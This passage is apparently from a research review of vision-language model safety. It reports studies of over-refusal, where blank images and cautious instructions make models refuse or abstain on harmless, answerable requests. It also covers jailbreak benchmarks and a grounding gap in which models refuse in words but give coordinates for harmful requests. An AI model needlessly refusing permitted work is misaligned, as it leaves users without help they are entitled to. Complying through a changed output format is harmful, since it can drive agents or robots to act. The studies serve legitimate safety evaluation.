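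4. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators removed faulty examples and changed mentions of a caption to mentions of an image.

They then fine-tuned two reasoning models with LoRA. The first three columns of the table show attack success rates (%), and the SIUO column shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Model and safety training | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailbreakV | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
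| R1-Onevision, none | 72.20 | 79.57 | 32.14 | 17.31 |
| R1-Onevision, VLGuard | 36.60 | 27.21 | 0.36 | 45.51 |
| R1-Onevision, Think in Safety | 15.80 | 21.79 | 0.00 | 71.26 |
| R1-Onevision, same answers without reasoning | 20.80 | 16.37 | 0.00 | 63.47 |
| LLaVA-CoT, none | 84.80 | 72.26 | 33.57 | 26.95 |
| LLaVA-CoT, VLGuard | 62.60 | 14.76 | 5.36 | 61.68 |
| LLaVA-CoT, Think in Safety | 12.20 | 8.87 | 0.00 | 74.85 |
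| LLaVA-CoT, same answers without reasoning | 28.60 | 6.67 | 2.14 | 67.66 |

Most of the improvement did not require the reasoning. Training on the answers alone produced 46 points of R1-Onevision's 54-point gain on SIUO and 56 points of LLaVA-CoT's 73-point gain on FigStep. Adding the reasoning produced the rest, but seems to have made MM-SafetyBench results slightly worse. Those two results are less certain because another table in the paper lists the 21.79% under LLaVA-CoT and the 8.87% under R1-Onevision.

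Training also did not ensure that safe reasoning led to a safe answer. On FigStep, it raised the share of requests for which R1-Onevision reasoned safely from 43.0% to 97.2%. But the model still gave a harmful answer after safe reasoning for 15.6% of requests, and these cases made up nearly all of the remaining failures.

MSSBench provides a limited check on over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score about 50%, because half of the situations are safe. R1-Onevision's score rose from 48.9% to 66.3% and LLaVA-CoT's from 51.7% to 59.2%, so the training did more than make them refuse everything.

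### The cost in refused harmless requests

Rong and colleagues found a much larger downside when they applied the same training to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In the table, the jailbreak score is the average of three benchmarks, and general ability is the average of five ordinary image benchmarks. The jailbreak and SIUO scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer.

| Training | Jailbreak score | SIUO score | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused (%) | General ability |
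|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.28 | 86.52 | 21.0 | 77.98 |
| VLGuard | 97.01 | 90.47 | 95.0 | 16.94 |
| Think in Safety | 97.69 | 88.80 | 64.0 | 52.02 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.02 | 94.31 | 20.0 | 78.75 |

After training on Think in Safety, the model refused 64% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, three times as many as before. Its SIUO score rose by 2.3 points, far less than in Lou and colleagues' tests of older models. Although the two studies score SIUO differently, a model that already handles most dangers can gain less safety from such training while still losing just as much usefulness.

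The training set-up may have increased the loss of general ability. Rong and colleagues updated all of the language backbone's weights and went through the data three times, while Lou and colleagues used LoRA and went through it one and a half times. The benchmark scores may also overstate the loss. Rong and colleagues explain that the models often stopped giving answers in the required format, and benchmarks can mark such answers wrong even when the content is right. That would help explain why VLGuard's ScienceQA score fell from 91.9% to 5.6%.

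### Rewarding correct safety judgments

SafeGRPO, Rong and colleagues' own method, uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They collected about 3,000 image-text pairs from VLGuard, SPA-VL and a text dataset, and had GPT-5 rate the safety of the image, the text and the combination. They dropped pairs with uncertain or middling ratings. In training, the model describes the image, labels each of the three as safe or unsafe, and then answers or refuses. A rule scores the result:

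$$R=F\,(0.5\,T+0.5\,B)$$

$F$ is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. $T$, the score for the labels, is 0 if the label for the combination of image and text is wrong. If that label is right, $T$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 if the image label is correct and 0.25 if the text label is correct. $B$ is 1 if the label for the combination is right and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

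When the image and the text are each safe but their combination is unsafe, a response that gets all three labels right and refuses scores 1. One that gets the labels right but answers anyway scores 0.5, and one that labels the combination safe scores 0. The rule directly penalizes correct reasoning followed by the wrong action, which remained the main failure after Think in Safety.

The model writes eight responses to each request, and training favors those that score above the group's average:

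$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score and $s$ is the standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625 and the values of $A$ are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the two correct refusals more likely and the other two responses less likely.

SafeGRPO improved both safety scores without raising over-refusal or lowering general ability. This agrees with *Beyond SFT* (2025), which proposed reinforcement learning after finding that supervised safety training often weakened the reasoning of text reasoning models. But SafeGRPO also used different data and explicit safety labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

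The reward rule detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" or "unsafe", so it could count a helpful answer that warns about something unsafe as a refusal. That might make the model less likely to warn users about everyday hazards.

The repairs made little difference on Deng and colleagues' everyday conversations. SafeGRPO lowered the share of them that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking handled safely from 6.2% to 5.1%, a difference of about two conversations. Several researchers worked on both SafeGRPO and DailySafe, which makes this weak result more credible. Think in Safety raised the share to 7.7%, and VLGuard lowered it to 1.2%. EchoSafe did best, at 13.0%. It leaves the model's weights alone and supplies relevant safety experience from earlier cases while the model runs.

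### Steering the first reasoning steps

Ghosal and colleagues' method, SafeThink, also needs no retraining. While the model reasons, the classifier Llama Guard 3 scores each step for safety. If a step falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and samples new versions of the step. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

Across five models, SafeThink cut average attack success from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at about 63.5%. Making the models skip their reasoning reduced attack success only to 31.1% and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. Attacks often worked without the written reasoning, so it is not the whole problem.

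Ghosal and colleagues argue that reasoning training leaves a model able to behave safely but unlikely to do so. When they sampled up to 20 versions of the next step without the phrase, even the safest stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two samples were enough. Adding "Wait, think again" instead did not work, so the pause alone can't explain the effect. But the phrase is also a new instruction, which a model may follow even if training erased its earlier refusals.

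Some of SafeThink's safety improvement may come from Llama Guard, the classifier that determines when it intervenes. The comparison doesn't include the simplest use of that classifier, refusing whenever it flags a step. Ghosal and colleagues tested usefulness on mathematics problems, which rarely look dangerous. Even there, a stricter threshold lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% because SafeThink interrupted harmless reasoning. Requests like those in MOSSBench would probably trigger SafeThink more often.

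## Attaching an image makes newer models refuse harmless requests

A blank image made the early open models more likely to answer harmful requests. Some newer models instead refuse more, even when the request is harmless. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, measured this by attaching the same blank white canvas to every request. The text of each request was complete on its own, and the canvas added no information about it.

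They tested four commercial models on three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contains ordinary instructions. The borderline set comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound toxic but are harmless. The last set contains harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which cover the same topics as that benchmark's harmful ones. GPT-5 mini judged which responses were refusals.

Share of harmless requests refused (%), without and with the canvas:

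| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

With the canvas attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly two-thirds of borderline requests, up from about one in eight without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse more of them. In three of the four models, the refusal rate for neutral requests barely changed, so the canvas mostly affected borderline requests in those models.

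### Comparing each request with itself

Zhang and colleagues sent each model every request twice, once as text alone and once with the canvas. They sent both versions during the same period so that any change in the service would affect both. Since the text was identical, a different outcome had to come from the attachment or chance. Commercial models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make them repeatable.

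They compared the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number refused only with the canvas and $c$ the number refused only without it. If the canvas has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big/2^{\,b+c}$$

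If the formula gives more than 1, $p$ is set to 1. If a model refuses 9 of 100 requests only with the canvas and 1 only without it, the refusal rate rises by 8 points and $p=2\times(1+10)/1024\approx0.02$. If the numbers were 20 and 12, the rate would also rise by 8 points, but $p$ would be about 0.22, which is much weaker evidence, because many requests change in both directions.

The original borderline sample covered only deception and harassment because it used the first 100 requests in OR-Bench's file, which is ordered by topic. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 requests, 30 from each of ten topics, with the three models that had reacted to the canvas. Adding the canvas raised refusal rates by 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Flash-Lite. Claude switched from answering to refusing on 158 requests and from refusing to answering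 on 1.

Refusals of harmless requests rose on every topic for every model, and 26 of the 30 increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The topic with the largest increase differed between models. For Claude it was deception, where refusals rose from 6.7% to 86.7%, and for Flash-Lite it was sexual topics.

An image might change the style of the answers, so the judge could make more errors with the canvas than without it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers to the 300 requests, the increases were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also had human labels for 100 answers from another study, in which the images carried content. Compared with those labels, GPT-5 mini overstated the refusal rate by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 for images. The difference is only 3.8 points, but with so few labels it could be as large as 15.9. Judge errors therefore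 can't explain the largest increases, though they might explain much of Flash-Lite's original 23 points.

### Other images and longer text

A line drawing of a rabbit also raised refusals of borderline requests, by 48 points for Claude, 31 for GPT-4o mini and 52 for Flash-Lite. In the same run, the blank white canvas raised them by 54, 30 and 23 points, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals rose by about 10 points with the drawing, but that increase was not significant in a larger test.

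For some models, the refusal rate depended heavily on which image was attached. Flash-Lite's rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and all 22 requests whose outcome changed were refused only with the black canvas. Compared with a blank image of the same shape, an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape raised refusals by 28 points for Claude and 30 for Flash-Lite. Other drawings and captions gave similar results, so these differences don't come from one unusual file. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied by at most 8 points across ten images.

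Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that Zhang and colleagues ran on their own servers, refused more often when the blank image was larger. It refused 54% of the requests with nothing added. A white canvas of 256 by 256 pixels raised that rate by 23 percentage points, and one of 1,536 by 1,536 pixels raised it by 36. Gray and black canvases showed the same trend. But a larger image also adds more tokens, and a model might refuse more because the input is longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the canvas with irrelevant text of about the same length, a control that the 2024 blank-image tests lacked.

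| Tokens added | Refused with extra text (%) | Refused with blank canvas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47 | 73 |
| About 260 | 50 | 76 |
| About 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

Extra text never raised refusals above 54%, so length does not explain the effect in this model.

### Telling the model to ignore the image

Instructing the models to ignore the image, which would be an easy fix for developers, removed only about a quarter of the increase in refusals. Zhang and colleagues told the models that the image was a placeholder without information and that they should answer as if it weren't there. The increase shrank from 54 to 42 points for Claude, from 30 to 23 for GPT-4o mini and from 23 to 17 for Flash-Lite.

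The instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more often. The canvas alone had not affected this model, but the canvas and the instruction together raised its refusals from 15% to 47%. To find out why, the researchers removed the image and built up the instruction in steps. The model refused 14% of requests without an instruction, 24% when told to respond to the text, and 40% when also told that any attached file was a placeholder. Replacing "file" with "image" changed the rate by only one percentage point. The model therefore refused more often when told that a file might be attached, even though there was no file.

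Qwen3-VL-8B reacted mainly to the image itself. Another test used the same system message with and without the canvas. The message mentioned images, but its wording was true in both cases. Attaching the canvas raised refusals from 59% to 79%, and no request that was refused without the canvas was answered with it.

### Hosted and self-run models

A commercial provider might send requests with images through an extra safety filter, so some refusals could come from the service rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues counted empty responses as refusals, so such a filter could raise the measured rates. To test this, they ran Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, both through Amazon's service and on their own servers. The canvas raised refusals by 7 points in both cases. This suggests that Amazon's service did not cause Gemma's increase, but a filter could still have contributed to the increases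 in the commercial models, which were three to seven times as large.

Qwen3-VL-8B gives stronger evidence that the rise in refusals doesn't require a filter. The researchers ran the model themselves with no filter, and the canvas raised its refusals by 32, 28 and 29 points in three runs. They picked this model for further study because it showed the largest effect of five open models, but a chance result would probably not have appeared again in two more runs.

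The table shows all seven open models, without and with the canvas.

| Model | Harmless borderline requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered harmfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37 → 38 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 → 13 | – |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

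Only Qwen3-VL-8B's change in refusals of harmless requests remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Pixtral and LLaVA moved in the opposite direction on harmful requests, answering many more of them when the blank image was attached. The LLaVA result agrees with the 2024 experiments. A blank image can therefore weaken refusals in one model and strengthen them in another. Zhang and colleagues found no label, such as how strongly a model had been trained for safety, that predicted which would happen.

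The cause in training is unknown. In the Qwen family, the large effect appeared only in the newest of three generations, but each release changed the vision encoder, the pretraining data and the safety training at once. One plausible cause is safety data in which most images are paired with refusals. Lee and colleagues' VLGuard model learned to refuse mainly when an image was present, which shows that such data can have this effect. Nobody outside the companies can check whether this happened in the commercial models.

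Those models are also no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Legacy models* page lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, as a legacy model and describes the move to Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google has redirected Gemini 2.5 Flash requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not test the successors, so their results don't show how current models behave.

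### Can an image be a fair warning sign?

It could be reasonable for a model to be more cautious when a request includes an image. If people attach images more often to risky requests, even a blank image is some evidence of risk. The results partly fit this explanation, since weak evidence of risk should make a model refuse more borderline requests but not more neutral ones. Only the providers have the traffic data to check whether requests with images are riskier.

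Zhang and colleagues instead tested something outsiders can measure, which is whether a model reacts the same way to every uninformative image. They argue that it should if the presence of an image is the warning sign. But Flash-Lite clearly reacts differently to black canvases than to white ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B's reaction changes with the image's size. They point to a related result by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, where marking part of a picture with a red circle led to refusals in 73.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for a white circle. Models may have learned to associate certain visual features with danger, whatever the request.

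This argument works less well for GPT-4o mini, which reacted almost equally to all the images. A model that reacts inconsistently to images could also be right to treat them as a sign of risk, even if it does so with poor precision. Some suspicion of a blank image might be justified, because attaching one to an unrelated question is odd and blank images had already helped attacks on early models.

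Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test natural photographs, so we can't infer from their results how often models needlessly refuse a sensitive question when someone attaches an ordinary photograph. Over-refusal benchmarks such as Ren and colleagues' don't measure this either, because they vary what the image shows and don't compare the same request with and without an image.

### What the extra refusals prevent

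The canvas also made the commercial models refuse more harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, which produced them in the same way as the harmless ones.

| Model | Attack success without → with canvas (%) | Harmful answers prevented (points) | Added refusals of borderline requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 18 | 51 |
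| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | 5 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 1 | −3 |

For the three models that reacted, attack success fell by 5 to 18 points, although GPT-4o mini's decrease was not quite significant ($p=0.063$). Whether this is worth the added refusals depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. If harmful requests make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic, the canvas pays off only when a harmful answer is at least $k$ times as bad:

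$$k=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{added refusals of harmless requests}}{\text{harmful answers prevented}}$$

For Claude, the second fraction is $51/18\approx2.8$. If 1% of requests are harmful, $k$ is about 280.

That number is probably much too high for ordinary traffic, because the formula treats every harmless request as borderline. Claude's refusals of neutral requests didn't rise, so if only one harmless request in twenty were borderline and the rest neutral, $k$ would fall to about 14. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the trade is worthwhile, and they note that the calculation ignores differences in severity and answers that only partly comply.

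They do conclude that the rise in refusals of harmless requests is "decoupled" from the drop in answers to harmful ones, so that safer models still refuse more harmless requests while the canvas prevents less and less harm. The four commercial models don't show this clearly. Claude had the largest change on both measures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost none on either. Qwen3-VL-8B is a better example, since it answered only 2% of the harmful requests without the canvas but refused 29 points more of the harmless ones with it.

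The benefit also depended on how the requests were worded. On a harder set of harmful requests, the canvas lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B from 17% to 7% when the requests were in plain language. When they were disguised as code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, though this difference was just short of statistically significant. In the ten plain-language cases that changed, the model without the canvas began by refusing but then complied. With the canvas, it kept refusing.

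### Abstaining from questions the model can answer

Telling a model to be cautious can also make it refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues examined AdaShield, a defense that adds a prompt asking the model to inspect the image and the request carefully. In most layers, the prompt moved the activations toward the harmful side for both harmful and harmless inputs, which would explain the needless refusals.

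In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision ordinary questions about pictures. They used 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and asked them once with a normal instruction and once with a "safety-constrained" one. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the normal instruction. Under the constrained one, it abstained on 32% of questions in VQA-v2, 28% in GQA and 56% in the object test POPE. Phi-3-Vision's abstention rates rose from 4–7% to 36–44%, while LLaVA-1.6 abstained on at most 13%.

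The constrained instruction calls the model "safe and cautious" but has little to do with safety in the usual sense. It tells the model to answer only when the evidence is clearly visible and to abstain otherwise, so some of the abstentions are reasonable. For example, when asked where the animals in a picture live, Qwen answered "In the zoo" under the normal instruction and "Not visible" under the constrained one. Other replies were counted as abstentions even though they effectively answered the question. When asked whether there was a car in the image, Qwen earlier answered "No" and then "Not visible", which the keyword check counted as an abstention.

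To find out whether the models still used the picture when they abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty compared each image with a heavily blurred copy. They took the first word of the model's response and measured how strongly each layer $l$ favored that word with either image:

$$V_l=z_l^{\text{clear}}-z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

Here $z$ is the word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the score is 9 with the clear image and 6 with the blurred one, $V_l$ is 3. A value near zero means the blur made no difference. When the models abstained, the image still influenced the first word, so they were still using it, though in Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6 its influence weakened in the deeper layers. But the first word of an abstention is usually something like "Not", and its score can depend on the image even if the model hasn't worked out the answer. Tracking the score of the correct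 answer would be a better test.

Gupta and Chakraborty's intervention comes closer to such a test. They computed the average difference in activations between questions the model abstained from and questions it answered, then subtracted this difference while the model ran. The difference is similar to the refusal directions in earlier sections. The table shows results under the constrained instruction before and after this edit.

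| Model and benchmark | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

On VQA-v2, Qwen gained 18 points of correct answers and 5 of wrong ones, which supports the claim that it had often abstained on questions it could answer. On POPE, it gained 27 points of correct answers and 30 of wrong ones (the figures after the edit add up to 102%). POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would have done about as well. Phi-3-Vision's POPE results fit the claim much better, since nearly all of the answers it gained were correct. The edit clearly controls whether a model abstains,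 but it varies widely in how often it recovers knowledge the model already had.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested caution about evidence separately from caution about harm. They gave three VLMs 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points, while telling them to refuse only harmful requests changed refusals by −2 to +13 points. This suggests that the abstentions in Gupta and Chakraborty's tests came mostly from the demand for clear evidence, not from the word "safe", although the two studies used different questions and models.

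Preference tuning can build the same caution into the weights. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of the unanswerable questions from 34.7% to 88.7% without an added instruction. In tests with and without the instruction about evidence, up to 24.1% of its responses mixed refusal language with an attempted answer. The tuned models still described all 176 test images when asked, but they may needlessly refuse answerable questions, since describing an image is easier than answering a specific question about it.

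## Models that refuse in words but comply with coordinates

When a user asks where something is in a picture, many VLMs can answer with a point or the corners of a box, written as numbers in a fixed format, instead of a sentence. A computer-using agent can click on that location, and a robot can move toward the object there, often before any person reads the answer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that models often refuse a harmful question in words but comply when the same question asks for a location. They call a request for a point or box a grounding request.

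### One question, two kinds of answer

Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in a pair share a picture and a purpose, but one asks for a sentence and the other for a point or box. The pairs cover three domains:

- **Direct harm:** 659 pairs from VLSU, in which a harmless picture becomes part of a harmful request. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote each request so that the answer was something visible in the picture.
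- **Social bias:** 14,578 pairs from BBQ-V, a test of visual stereotypes. Nothing in the picture answers the question, so picking out a person requires a stereotype.
- **Physical safety:** 164 pairs from Asimov-2.0, a set of safety rules for robots. Gemini turned each rule into a request to cause the harm that the rule should prevent.

Share of harmful requests refused (%):

| Domain and form of answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B | Average |
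|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, words | 93.6 | 56.8 | 45.3 | 78.0 | 41.0 | 62.9 |
| Direct harm, coordinates | 74.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Social bias, words | 88.9 | 73.4 | 42.3 | 88.8 | 86.1 | 75.9 |
| Social bias, coordinates | 40.9 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| Physical safety, words | 86.0 | 27.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 43.8 |
| Physical safety, coordinates | 39.6 | 3.7 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 12.7 |

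In every domain, every model refused less often when asked to answer with coordinates than when asked to answer in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model in both formats, but in domains other than direct harm, it refused less than half as often with coordinates as with words.

The most extreme case is VisionReasoner on social bias, where refusals fell from 86.1% to 0.6%. This model writes out its reasoning before it gives a box. On social bias, its reasoning supported refusal for 64.5% of requests, yet it marked a person in more than 99% of cases. Lou and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between reasoning and answer in other reasoning models. In the other domains, VisionReasoner's reasoning supported refusal much less often, for only 12.5% of direct-harm requests and 3.0% of physical-safety requests.

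The pairs don't perfectly isolate the effect of output form. Each grounding request uses the model's own template, and Qwen3-VL's template includes an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Some of the compliance may come from that instruction. Another limitation is that Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own.

### Separating refusal from inability

A model might give no location because it can't find the target. The judge counted empty answers and answers that marked only irrelevant objects as refusals. Failures to find the target would therefore raise the measured refusal rate for coordinates and make the gap look smaller than it is.

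Shayegani and colleagues measured ability separately with PointArena, a set of 982 ordinary location tasks in which a point is correct if it falls within the target's outline. Qwen3-VL succeeded on 65.5% of the tasks and VisionReasoner on 62.4%. Each model refused at most 1% of harmless grounding requests on similar subjects.

This check matters even more for repairs, because a model that can no longer locate anything would look perfectly safe. One experimental training mixture, which contained no examples of answering with coordinates, had this effect. After training on it, Qwen3-VL "refused" nearly every harmful grounding request, but it also refused every harmless one, and its PointArena score dropped to 6.7%.

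### Instructions to refuse

A format that asks for coordinates has no obvious place for a refusal. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models that must choose from a list of only harmful options. Adding an explicit refusal option and a safety instruction substantially reduced the risk for the more capable models.

Shayegani and colleagues tried two system prompts, standing instructions placed before the user's request. One told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests. The other added that the model could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates, such as a tiny box in the top-left corner. They left out Molmo2 because it doesn't accept system prompts.

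Share of harmful grounding requests refused (%), with no system prompt, the general instruction, and the instruction with placeholders:

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 74.1 → 88.8 → 88.3 | 7.7 → 20.9 → 35.4 | 9.7 → 31.0 → 39.5 | 3.9 → 2.7 → 3.0 |
| Social bias | 40.9 → 66.8 → 67.8 | 5.3 → 36.2 → 23.6 | 15.0 → 21.6 → 11.8 | 0.6 → 0.7 → 0.8 |
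| Physical safety | 39.6 → 65.9 → 73.2 | 3.7 → 11.6 → 23.8 | 4.9 → 8.5 → 11.0 | 3.0 → 4.3 → 1.2 |

Claude improved considerably, but mostly because of the general instruction. The lack of a way to refuse is probably not the main problem, because if it were, the placeholder should have helped all the models much more. Even with these prompts, every model refused less often when answering with coordinates than when answering in words.

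The prompts also made Qwen3-VL refuse harmless requests. With the placeholder prompt, it refused 43.7% of the harmless VLSU questions in words, up from none.

### Training on refusals in coordinate form

Shayegani and colleagues repair this failure with a small training set containing three kinds of examples. For one version of Qwen3-VL, they used 120 refusals, 100 of them to grounding requests, along with 1,548 ordinary location tasks and 1,400 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The location tasks preserve the model's ability to find things, and the harmless requests discourage over-refusal.

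The researchers had the model itself answer each harmless request and kept the answer only if the model neither refused nor picked the wrong target. Training a model on its own correct answers, called self-distillation, preserves the way it already responds.

They tested two kinds of refusal. A plain refusal is an ordinary sentence. A placeholder refusal keeps the required format, giving a reason in a text field and placing a box in the corner of the picture.

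| Test (%) | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, plain | Qwen3-VL, placeholder | VisionReasoner, before | VisionReasoner, plain | VisionReasoner, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm refused, coordinates | 9.7 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 97.4 | 94.5 |
| Social bias refused, coordinates | 15.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 0.6 | 95.8 | 83.8 |
| Physical safety refused, coordinates | 4.9 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
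| Physical safety refused, words | 45.7 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 20.1 | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | 15.3 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| PointArena success | 65.5 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 63.5 |

Refusals rose sharply, and the models could still locate things as well as before. Over-refusal on MOSSBench also rose, but it stayed far below the levels after VLGuard or Think in Safety.

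The choice between the two kinds of refusal depends on what receives the answer. VisionReasoner's two versions differ only in how they refuse, and the plain one refused more in five of six tests. But it dropped the required format whenever it refused, which could break a program that expects coordinates. A placeholder avoids that problem, though the program still has to recognize it, or an agent might click in the corner of the screen. Qwen3-VL's versions are harder to compare because the placeholder version was trained on 300 refusals and the plain one on 120.

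The low over-refusal on social bias may partly reflect a cue in the data. In both the training and test data, the researchers made biased questions harmless by adding facts that identified the right person, such as each person's job. The harmful questions never included such facts, so a model could learn to refuse any question about people that lacks them. Harmless questions that the picture alone can answer, such as which person is holding a cup, would test this.

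### Which training data made the difference

To find the cause of the gap, Shayegani and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B without parts of the data. In one version, all the safety examples, both refusals and harmless answers, were in words, and in another they were all in coordinates. Both versions kept the ordinary location tasks.

| Safety examples | Direct harm, coordinates | Social bias, coordinates | Physical safety, coordinates | Direct harm, words | Social bias, words | Physical safety, words | MOSSBench, harmless |
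|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Words only | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Coordinates only | 94.2 | 91.7 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 84.8 | 55.0 |

(All figures are refusal rates in percent.)

Refusals in words did not carry over to coordinates, where the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 3%, although refusals in coordinates did carry over to words in all three domains. This supports the researchers' explanation that safety training teaches models to refuse in sentences and location training teaches them to produce coordinates, so neither teaches them to refuse a grounding request.

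The words-only version had 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the coordinates-only version. Those 20 were enough to raise refusals in words for direct harm and physical safety, so too little data doesn't fully explain the lack of transfer. But none of them concerned social bias, so the 0.0% in that column is weak evidence about transfer.

The 1,548 location tasks may explain why the words-only version had lower refusal rates than the original model. Every grounding request it saw in training was answered with coordinates, so it may have learned to always answer such requests that way. Training on the location tasks alone would show how much they contribute.

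The coordinates-only version refused 55% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, probably because MOSSBench asks for answers in words and this version's training data no longer included the 1,000 harmless examples answered in words. It still had harmless grounding examples, and it refused at most 4.3% of harmless grounding requests. Harmless examples therefore seem to prevent over-refusal mainly for the form of answer they contain. When trained without any harmless examples, the model refused 91.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests.

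Shayegani and colleagues also looked at the models' activations at the end of each request. They measured how far an activation $h$ lies along the line from the average harmless text request, $\mu_0$, to the average harmful one, $\mu_1$:

$$p=\frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 matches the harmless average, and a value of 1 matches the harmful average. Before training, VisionReasoner's harmful grounding requests averaged 0.08 and its harmless ones 0.04. After training with plain refusals, the averages were 0.49 and 0.11, so the training mostly shifted the harmful requests. The low starting value doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the harm, because it could have done so along other directions.

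### Transfer to robot safety

None of the training data came from Asimov-2.0, so the physical-safety results test whether the repair extends to a new domain. Training on plain refusals raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for coordinates from 4.9% to 68.9%, above the original model's 45.7% when answering in words.

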